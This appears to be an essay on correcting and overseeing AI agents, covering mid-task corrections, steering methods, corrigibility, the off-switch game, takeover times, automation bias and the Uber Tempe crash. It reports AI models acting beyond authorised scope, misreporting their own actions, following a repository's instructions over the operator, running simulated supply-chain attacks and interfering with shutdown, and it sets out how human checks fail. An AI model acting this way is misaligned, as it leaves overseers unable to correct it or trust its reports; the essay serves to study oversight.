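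The loss disappeared on two easier sets of mathematics problems, but only shrank on harder mathematics and programming, when the correction was followed by a short note in the model's own voice stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This also shows that obedience can depend heavily on wording the operator would never think of typing, so the software should add it for her and prevent attackers from doing the same. Continuing with the correction usually took less reasoning in total than starting again, but restarting with the corrected problem looks safer if a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

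These results may not carry over to the largest commercial models, whose providers don't let outsiders insert text into their reasoning. Size seems to help up to a point, since Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B responded properly to corrections but Qwen3-1.7B struggled with them even on easy problems.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 165 tasks on realistic copies of websites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. The agent began with an incomplete or mistaken request. After it had taken about 60% of the actions that request would have needed, a message added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition.

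When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty. Mistral Large 3, the weakest of the six models, reached 23% within thirty. The other models also improved quickly at first and then hardly at all. An operator who sees no sign of the change after about ten actions should probably pause the agent instead of waiting longer.

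Opus did not necessarily ignore 45% of the messages, since some of the tasks are difficult even with complete instructions. The messages helped a great deal. Compared with runs that never received the update, the added requirement turned 70 of Opus's failures into successes and only one success into a failure. Because those runs lacked the update entirely, the comparison does not show how much harder a task becomes because part of it arrives late. Anthropic has since released several stronger models.

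The messages in this experiment never made earlier work invalid, but real corrections often do. When the operator tells the refund agent to check the photographs, forty refunds that it approved without a proper check may still be on hold, and she hasn't said what to do with them. She should state whether a correction applies to past work.

### Instructions in long sessions

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Long-running agents such as Codex and Claude Code therefore have to compact their context, which means replacing earlier text with a shorter version (*Context Compaction Theory*, 2026). An operator's correction from the first hour will affect the agent's work in the fifth only if every compaction in between has kept it. If each compaction has a 95% chance of keeping the correction, independently of the others, it has about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

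Compaction matters less when the information is also stored outside the conversation. In *CompAct-Bench* (2026), compaction became harder at later stages of search tasks but not of programming tasks, where the files preserve much of the progress. That experiment concerned task state, but the same reasoning should apply to instructions. An operator's correction is safer in a file that the harness adds to the context after every compaction than in the conversation, and a limit that must never lapse should be set in the agent's permissions.

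Starting a new session can have a similar effect. According to *Always-On Agents*, coding agents lose track of a project's conventions from one session to the next and repeat known mistakes. Users may therefore need to add a correction to the system prompt for it to keep working in later sessions.

### Missed targets and side effects

An instruction can correct the behavior it targets and still make the system worse. Suppose the refund agent approves 40% of invalid claims and 90% of valid ones. The operator tells it to be stricter, hoping to reduce approvals of invalid claims to 10% without affecting valid ones. Afterwards it approves 15% of invalid claims, close to her target, but only 70% of valid ones. If the shop checks only invalid claims, it will conclude that the correction worked.

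Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure the two kinds of error separately. Let $z_0$ be the behaviour before the instruction, $z^*$ the behaviour requested and $\hat{z}$ the result, each a list of scores between 0 and 1. The error $e = z^* - \hat{z}$ has a part $e_\parallel$ in the direction of the requested change and a part $e_\perp$ at right angles to it. Then

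$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lVert e_\parallel \rVert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\lVert e_\perp \rVert}{\lVert \hat{z} - z_0 \rVert}$$

For the refund agent, miscalibration is 0.05 divided by 0.30, or about 0.17, and the side-effect score is 0.20 divided by 0.32, or about 0.62. A side-effect score of 0 would mean that only what the operator asked for changed, and a score of 1 would mean that none of the change was in the direction she requested.

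Chang and colleagues applied the measure to rewriting. They asked models to change the reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length of 64 source texts, with 32 requests for each. Larger models came closer to the target, but their side effects hardly shrank. Llama-3.3-70B, which had the smallest side effects of the Llama models, still had a median of 0.718, which corresponds to moving about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. For instance, when asked to make a text harder to read, the model also made it more formal.

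The side effects were still severe when the model was told not to change anything else. Generating several versions and keeping the best one worked better. With four attempts, the small Llama-3.1-8B had a lower overall error than GPT-4.1 with one. This is a sensible way to steer a system that writes drafts, but it doesn't help once an agent has already acted, for example by sending a payment.

The tests cover single-step rewriting by models that are now at least a year old. The measure will stay useful longer than the scores, because testers can apply it to any system once they have listed the behaviours that should stay the same. Writing that list is the difficult part, since the score doesn't include side effects that nobody thought to measure.

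### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights through further training on chosen examples or rewards. It takes too long to stop tonight's faulty refunds, but it suits a fault that keeps coming back.

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a simpler version of the rewriting task, with only reading difficulty and formality, and rewarded low total error. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, but side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The original model's side effects were low partly because it returned the text unchanged in 13% of cases, which the fine-tuned model no longer did. Rewarding only low side effects almost eliminated them, but the model missed its target by more than before. A developer who trains an agent to avoid unwanted changes therefore has to check that it still does what people ask.

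Fine-tuning may change how often a model obeys other instructions, including ones unrelated to the fine-tuning, so the developer should measure this again before release.

### Changing internal activations

Somebody with access to the model's internals can also change its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it runs. In the simplest method, researchers collect activations $h$ from texts that express a concept, such as politeness, and from texts that don't. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $w$. During a run they then replace $h$ with

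$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. This seems closer to a real control than an instruction does. It acts whether or not the model reads a sentence correctly, and the operator can turn it up, down or off in the middle of an answer.

Steering a language model by changing its internal activations has so far worked less well than prompting it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods, including prompting, on 500 concepts, using two versions of Google's Gemma-2 with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it addressed the request and how fluently it read. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a method that expresses the concept but ruins the answer scores badly.

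| Method | What it changes | Mean score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The text the model reads | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, three variants | The weights or a trained add-on | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method | Activations, in a direction found by training | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | Activations | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | 0.165 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, each with a label such as "references to bridges". In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders scored low partly because their features were poorly chosen and labelled. With better-selected features, their autoencoders come close to LoRA, one of the fine-tuning variants. But LoRA scored only 0.615 in the original comparison, well below prompting.

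Newer methods can have a stronger effect than prompting, but with greater side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, and also measured side effects on mathematics, general knowledge, bias, refusals and truthfulness. Every activation method that had a stronger effect than the paper's main form of prompting also had greater side effects overall. On the smaller Gemma-2 model, one of the strongest methods raised the rating for the concept by 1.31 points, against 0.96 for prompting, but lowered the rating for answering the question by 0.48, against 0.11. With questions in other languages, this loss of relevance grew for 11 of the 13 methods compared, including prompting.

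Both comparisons used Gemma-2, a model from 2024. In AxBench, prompting scored much higher on the larger version than on the smaller one, while the activation methods gained little or got worse, so the gap may well be wider for current models.

Activation steering could still be useful when a model disregards its instructions. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports that Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user when the user and the system prompt conflicted. It obeyed the system prompt in 13.2% of conflicts, and changing its activations raised that to 53.0%. The improvement is large, but it comes from one model and four kinds of conflict, and a control that works about half the time is too unreliable to serve as an override. Deployers who can reach a model only through a provider's interface usually can't change its activations.

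Activations look more promising for detecting problems than for steering the model. In AxBench, a detector based on the difference between average activations identified concepts slightly better than a language model that read the text (0.942 against 0.929, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). At the refund shop, such a detector might show the operator when to step in, even if an ordinary instruction were better for correcting the model.

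### Staying within the authorised scope

An agent can follow every explicit instruction and still do things that nobody authorised. OpenAI had planned to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September, largely for this reason. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

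Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for giving up before a task is complete. Jain described the balance between persistence and staying in scope as difficult. For example, when the payment service rejects a refund, a persistent agent looks for another way to pay it. The shop wants this if the service is overloaded, but not if somebody has just blocked the agent's payments. The error message may look the same in both cases, so a block imposed by an operator should be labelled as one, and the agent should be trained to treat it as final.

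These press accounts, which draw largely on a Wall Street Journal report, don't give the model's failure rate or the rate OpenAI would have accepted. The decision still shows that a developer can treat staying in scope as a condition for release, even for a model more capable than its predecessor.

The inaccurate accounts are arguably the worse fault for an operator. She can correct an agent that goes too far if she knows about it, but if the agent reports that it has paid nothing since her instruction and she believes it, she has no reason to step in. She should get information about payments from the payment service's own records.

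Outside tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra gave similar results. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on, Mint reports. The attacks were simulated and touched no real systems. Scope failures can also begin with an ordinary instruction. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* describes an OpenAI agent that was told to post its results only on Slack but followed a public repository's instruction to submit a pull request (a proposed change to the repository's files) on GitHub.

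### What an agent learns from interruptions

Training can teach an agent to avoid the people who interrupt it, even if nobody intends this. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) analyses this problem using the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which earns a higher reward. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, the operator stops it and brings it back in. The robot may learn to stay inside, although fetching boxes is the more valuable job.

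Roughly, Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it still learns the behaviour that would be best in a world without interruptions. Whether it does so depends on a detail of the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, which brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new situation $s'$, they move the estimate towards a target:

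$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\quad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{taken}})$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Q-learning updates as if the best available action comes next, while Sarsa uses the action that actually came next.

Suppose a box from outside is worth 10, a box from inside is worth 6, and returning empty-handed is worth 0. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning values going outside at 10, because it uses the value of the best next action, which is fetching a box. The robot keeps going out, and the operator keeps bringing it back when it rains. Sarsa averages over the actions that were taken, and half of those were forced returns, so it values going outside at 5 and the robot stays in to earn 6. Orseau and Armstrong make Sarsa safe by replacing the forced action in the target with the one the robot's own policy would have chosen, which brings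 the value back to 10.

The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a learner that keeps trying all of them. The operator must therefore let some runs continue, at least while the robot is learning, or the robot would never find out that a box outside is worth 10. Language models don't meet these assumptions, so the result isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

If training counts an interrupted task as a failure, a language model may learn to avoid whatever tends to bring the operator in, such as asking questions or reporting problems. This is because reinforcement learning for language models, like Sarsa, mostly strengthens the actions that led to high rewards in runs that actually took place. Leaving interrupted runs out of the training data removes the penalty, but then the model can't learn from the runs where the operator stepped in because it had made a mistake. A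 better approach might be to judge the model's work up to the interruption and then its response to the interruption. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues suggest something similar for reasoning models, which is to train them with simulated interruptions, rewarding correct answers and penalizing the failures the researchers observed.

### Corrigibility

A safely interruptible robot has learned no reason to avoid its stop button, but it may also have no reason to keep the button working. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong proposed a stronger requirement in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. It should tolerate or help with attempts to change it or shut it down, and it should not deceive or manipulate the people responsible for it. It should also repair a broken safety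 measure, or at least report it, and make sure that any new system it builds can be corrected too.

Almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to resist shutdown. An agent whose goal is to process refunds will process fewer if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist even without a wish to survive. This reasoning would fit the interference with shutdown that Schlatter and colleagues observed, although such a test can't by itself establish the cause.

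Soares and colleagues examined giving an agent a bonus whenever somebody presses its shutdown button. If finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth nothing, the designer sets the bonus at 10. The agent then gains nothing by preventing the press. But it also loses nothing if the button stops working, so it has no reason to report the fault or to build a button into a second agent it creates. They concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

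In 2024, Elliott Thornley proposed a different solution, an agent that has preferences only between courses of events in which it runs for the same length of time. It would rather process 100 refunds in an hour than 50, but it has no preference between an hour with 100 refunds and two hours with 200. This differs from the indifference that the bonus creates. Somebody who is exactly indifferent between two jobs will take whichever adds ten euros to the salary, and an indifferent agent could likewise resist shutdown for a small gain. Thornley's agent would still have no preference after such a gain, so it would not accept even a small loss to delay its shutdown.

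Critics such as John Wentworth and David Lorell doubt that such gaps in an agent's preferences would last. An agent with gaps can pass up a series of trades that would have left it better off by its own standards, so it has some reason to fill the gaps, and its completed preferences could again include one for running longer. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid bad outcomes by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. He and his colleagues have trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly as the proposal requires, but those settings are much simpler than the one a language model faces when it handles a shop's refunds. The proposal deals only with shutdown, so an agent that satisfied it might still resist an operator who wanted to change its goals and leave it running.

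## Whether the operator notices and acts in time

Even a fully corrigible agent needs somebody to correct it. A better stop button speeds up only the last step, when the operator acts. The operator first has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is and decide what to do, and all four steps have to be finished before the harm becomes unavoidable.

At the waterworks, the result of a hand-taken sample might appear as one line among forty on the operator's screen. If she notices it, she still has to realize that the sample is right and the sensor is wrong, even though the sensor has been reliable for years. Then she has to decide whether one sample justifies cutting off a town's water at three in the morning. How quickly she can close the valve matters only after she has decided to close it.

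### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. This assumes that oversight is meant to reduce risk.

Causal power means that the overseer can change the system or its effects. She lacks it if the stop button is broken or if nobody in her workplace acts on her objections.

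An operator has epistemic access when she knows enough to recognise the risk and an action that would reduce it. The waterworks operator lacked this on the night of the slime because her screen looked normal.

Self-control means the operator can choose any of the available actions and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Even a conscientious operator may miss the one vehicle that needs intervention.

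An operator has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk. A night operator whose bonus depends on uninterrupted supply might read the sample correctly but still leave the problem to the day shift. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that interface designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests, but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. The water company could also change the terms of the bonus.

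Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who meets all of the first three conditions is morally responsible. A company therefore can't make an operator responsible merely by giving her the title of overseer. People seem to sense this. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. An operator who has learned that her decisions change nothing may well stop watching closely.

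Designers can use the four conditions to find out what an arrangement lacks. The conditions don't specify how much knowledge or attention is enough, or how quickly a person who meets all four will act, so designers have to measure both.

### How long drivers take to take over

Automated driving probably offers the best measurements of how quickly people take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combines 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. It counts the time from the car's request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

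Much of this spread reflects how much time the drivers had. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave them a 60-second countdown. The mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in low-urgency ones. A low-urgency drill therefore doesn't show how fast an operator could respond in an emergency.

The table shows average differences between conditions within the same experiments. The figures for closed eyes, other traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five experiments or fewer.

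| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed before the takeover | 1.19 s longer |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s longer |
| Visual task with hands free | 0.29 s longer |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Second takeover instead of first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s shorter |

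Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. The factors that did matter are worth applying to other systems, so the waterworks alarm should make a noise and the operator should practise the shutdown. The times measured for drivers don't apply to the waterworks, because a driver who looks up can usually see the problem, while the operator has to work out which of two instruments is wrong.

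Even for cars, these times are probably optimistic. Only five of the experiments used a real car, and people in a simulator generally expect something to happen. The times also don't measure how well people drove afterwards (Martens and Zhang, 2020, *Transition from automated to manual driving*), so a driver who steers the wrong way after one second still counts as fast.

### Why a requirement needs a percentile

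If an engineer sets the takeover deadline at the mean, 2.72 seconds, a large share of drivers will miss it, and those drivers are the ones who crash. Martens and Zhang describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times and warn that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages.

One can estimate how much longer. In experiments that reported both figures, the mean was about 1.123 times the median. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a common assumption for response times, this ratio determines the spread $\sigma$, and from it the time $t_p$ by which a proportion $p$ of drivers have taken over:

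$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2} = 1.123, \quad \text{so } \sigma \approx 0.48; \qquad t_p = \text{median} \times e^{z_p\,\sigma}$$

Here $z_p$ is the standard normal quantile, which is 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, the median is 2.42 seconds. About 40% of drivers would miss the engineer's deadline. Ninety percent would take over within 4.5 seconds and 99% within 7.4 seconds.

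The required success rate therefore determines which percentile of response time to use. If the override has to work nine times in ten, the deadline must allow for the 90th percentile of the operator's total response time, from the first sign of the fault to the finished action. Testers should measure this total directly. Adding the 90th percentiles of the separate steps would usually overstate it, because few people are slow at every step.

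Conditions that slow the average driver also tend to widen the spread of takeover times, since the means and standard deviations in the experiments were highly correlated (0.82). For drivers holding a device, the mean was 3.61 seconds. On the same log-normal assumption, 99% of them would have taken over within 9.9 seconds. UN Regulation No. 157 lets the car begin its minimum risk manoeuvre 10 seconds after the demand to take over, so a driver who needed 9.9 seconds would have almost no time left.

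High percentiles take a lot of trials to measure. Many of the experiments had about 20 participants, far too few to show what the slowest 1% do. A company that can't run hundreds of trials should add a generous margin or, better, build a fallback for when the operator doesn't respond at all.

### Automation bias, vigilance and alert fatigue

Takeover experiments mostly measure response time from when something alerts the driver. In many AI systems, nothing alerts the operator, so she has to discover the fault herself.

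Automation bias makes the operator less likely to notice a problem and act in time. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews research on two kinds of error it causes. People make errors of omission when they fail to act because the machine hasn't flagged a problem, as the waterworks operator would if she skipped a sample because the screen looked normal. They make errors of commission when they follow the machine's wrong advice, as she would if she raised the dose because the screen recommended it. Green reports that the bias can persist after training. If so, the AI Act's duty to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it may not reduce it much.

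People can also trust a system too little and override accurate outputs, as Sterz and colleagues note. A high rate of intervention is therefore not in itself a sign of good oversight.

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, declines over time even in motivated people. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and report its occasional double jumps. The volunteers missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half hour. A more reliable AI system makes the task harder because faults are rarer. If the waterworks has one dosing fault every two years and five operators share the shifts equally, each will meet a fault about once in ten years.

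One remedy is to plant faults so that operators see them more often. Airport scanners do this by inserting images of weapons into scans of real luggage. AESIA wants its forced-error mode kept out of live operation. That is right for insulin doses, but a planted alarm that can't affect the process seems much less risky.

Alert fatigue comes from the opposite problem, too many warnings. Doctors override most of the drug-safety warnings that prescribing software shows them. Many of these overrides are reasonable, since the doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs together for years. But if only one warning in a hundred matters, a doctor who dismisses them all without reading is right 99 times out of 100, and she sees no sign in her daily work that she has stopped checking. Removing the warnings that almost nobody needs should help more than telling her to be more careful, which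 probably won't work for long.

### People who supervise coding agents

Some of the largest recent datasets on how people supervise AI systems come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Under its original default settings, users approved each action before the agent took it. They could instead turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent when they saw a problem.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

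Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, since somebody who approves each step has less need to interrupt. But the data include only the interruptions that happened, not the ones that should have. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons look more like ordinary steering than preventing harm. Claude itself classified the reasons, and people unhappy with the product had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

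The length of turns also limits how well users can catch mistakes by watching. The median turn took around 45 seconds, so in half of all turns the user had less time than that to notice a mistake and stop it. By January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 45 minutes, long enough for a user's attention to lapse. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. These questions don't rely on the user watching closely, but they help only if the agent detects its own uncertainty.

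Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the permission prompts they saw. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. To learn more, Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

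Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them careless, but they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026), by an outside developer, calls for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims but readily accepts that frequent confirmation prompts don't lead to safe behaviour.

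A failure rate of 86% is far above the 10% that HSE gives as typical for an operator in a well-designed system. An alarm signals that something is probably wrong, but the prompt to approve a dangerous command looks just like the fifty harmless ones before it. Designers therefore shouldn't use HSE's figure to estimate how reliable routine approvals are.

Users also gave up control voluntarily. Anthropic found that 62% of them had at some point bypassed permissions altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

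Users treated plans quite differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. Some of these rejections must have been matters of taste, so the figure suggests that users read plans but doesn't show that they spot dangers in them. Asking users to approve a plan and then only the few irreversible actions looks like a better use of their attention than asking about every command. Those few actions still need approval because an agent can depart from its plan.

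### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

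| Time before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the spot where she put her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Repeatedly changes the classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency; suppresses braking for one second without an alert | Looking down |
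| About 1 s | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Switches off because the operator has taken the wheel | Starts to steer |
| 0.7 s after impact | Off | Brakes |

The car recognised the danger late because of two design choices. It did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing track of Herzberg's movement towards its lane.

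Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system would check the hazard and the operator could take over. But the system did not alert her during that time, so the second could help only an operator who was already watching. When the alert came, she had 0.2 seconds left, less than a tenth of the mean takeover time in the experiments. Even 1.2 seconds would have been too short for most drivers. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving.

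The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Based on the recorded speeds and distances, the car was about 110 metres away when it first detected Herzberg and could have stopped within about 22 metres of hard braking. If she was already visible then, someone watching the road would have had roughly four seconds to start braking.

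This operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and passed without incident, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap of the test route. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes or so before the crash. Uber's procedures told operators to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake pedal, which is a demanding posture for someone who mostly has nothing to do. Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one five months earlier, Streetsblog USA reports, citing Bloomberg. That removed a second person who could have watched the road and might have objected to the phone.

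In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operator had causal power, because braking or steering would have disengaged the system at any moment. She could have gained epistemic access by looking through the windscreen. But she was not paying attention, and it is debatable how far that was her own choice. The NTSB named her distraction by the phone as the probable cause, but called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes.

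Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Green's case against oversight duties

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight encourage this kind of outcome. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee the algorithms. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't. The rules can therefore do harm by giving an agency a reason to adopt a flawed algorithm it might otherwise have rejected. A biased system for assessing benefit claims that would be unacceptable on its own looks acceptable once a clerk can overrule it, even if she hardly ever does. The public gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the clerk.

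Sterz and colleagues describe a related irony. Companies often build AI systems to make better decisions than human experts, and then appoint those same experts to catch the systems' mistakes.

Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that the planned oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review that justification. He doesn't conclude that people should have no control.

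Defenders of oversight reply that people have caught errors by automated systems in several studies, and that better interfaces can help them. Sterz and colleagues point to a method in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a guaranteed minimum probability. The system goes ahead if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. On certain tasks this led to more accurate decisions, and it saves the person's attention for the doubtful cases. But the person never sees the cases where the system is confident but wrong. At the waterworks, a system that relied on its sensor would have gone ahead all night without consulting anyone.

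Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, so practice helps people perform an action they already know they must take. Training seems to help less with noticing the need to act, because automation bias can persist after it.

Workload limits address a problem that Green stresses. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes him as saying that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. A requirement could easily set a maximum length for oversight shifts or a maximum number of cases. The experiment with the coding testers suggests that these limits wouldn't be enough on their own, since the testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

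The reply closest to Green's position is to demand evidence. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a course on automation bias. This is cheap, but it doesn't show that anybody would press the button. The alternative is an empirical test that records whether overseers, monitoring the system for a set period, detect the faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the outputs accurately. Such tests need specialists, the results may not apply to another workplace, and it is unclear how often a company should repeat them after an update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt.

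Green's evidence concerns officials who judge cases one by one, often without ever learning whether they were right. His pessimism probably applies less to an operator who responds to a loud, specific alarm by pressing one button, because that task is much easier. But he is right that a company relying on human oversight should have to prove that the oversight works. A company that can't afford to test whether its overseers catch errors should assess whether the system's risks would be acceptable without them.

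## When an override improves the result and when it worsens it

An operator who notices a warning and acts in time can still make the wrong decision. If the operator at the waterworks trusts a faulty test and closes the tank outlet, she needlessly cuts off a town's water. Whether the power to override improves results depends on how often people are right when they use it, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how well the system would have done alone.

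### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot can immediately take an action whose value to the human is uncertain, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

If the human always chooses correctly, proposing an action and letting her decide is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because she allows only the good actions. A robot built to maximise value for her therefore has no reason to disable its off switch. This approach to corrigibility differs from rewarding the agent for shutdown, because the incentive comes from the robot's uncertainty about what she wants.

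People do make mistakes, however. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the human makes the wrong choice at rate $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{acting} &= 0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4\\
\text{switching off} &= 0\\
\text{deferring} &= 0.8 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.2 \times 20\,e = 8 - 12e
\end{aligned}$$

Deferring to the human is better than acting only if the human's error rate $e$ is below one third. Acting has a value of 4, while deferring has a value of 8 if the human never errs, 5 if they err a quarter of the time, and 2 if they decide by coin flip.

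The example assumes that asking the human costs nothing. If each referral costs 1, the permissible error rate falls from a third to a quarter. If it costs 4, even a human who makes no errors isn't worth asking.

It also assumes that she is equally prone to both kinds of mistake. If she stops a share $c$ of the bad actions and wrongly blocks a share $b$ of the good ones, deferring to her gains $4c - 8b$ over acting. Deferring therefore helps only if she stops bad actions at more than twice the rate at which she blocks good ones. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with coding agents refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, deferring to her would be better than acting only if she wrongly blocked fewer than 6.8% of good actions.

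Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who mostly errs when little is at stake. This assumption is probably too optimistic, given how many of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. The researchers accept that some people shouldn't have an off switch, such as an unaccompanied toddler being taken to preschool by a self-driving car. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds cases where people cannot process the data fast enough, such as share trading in milliseconds.

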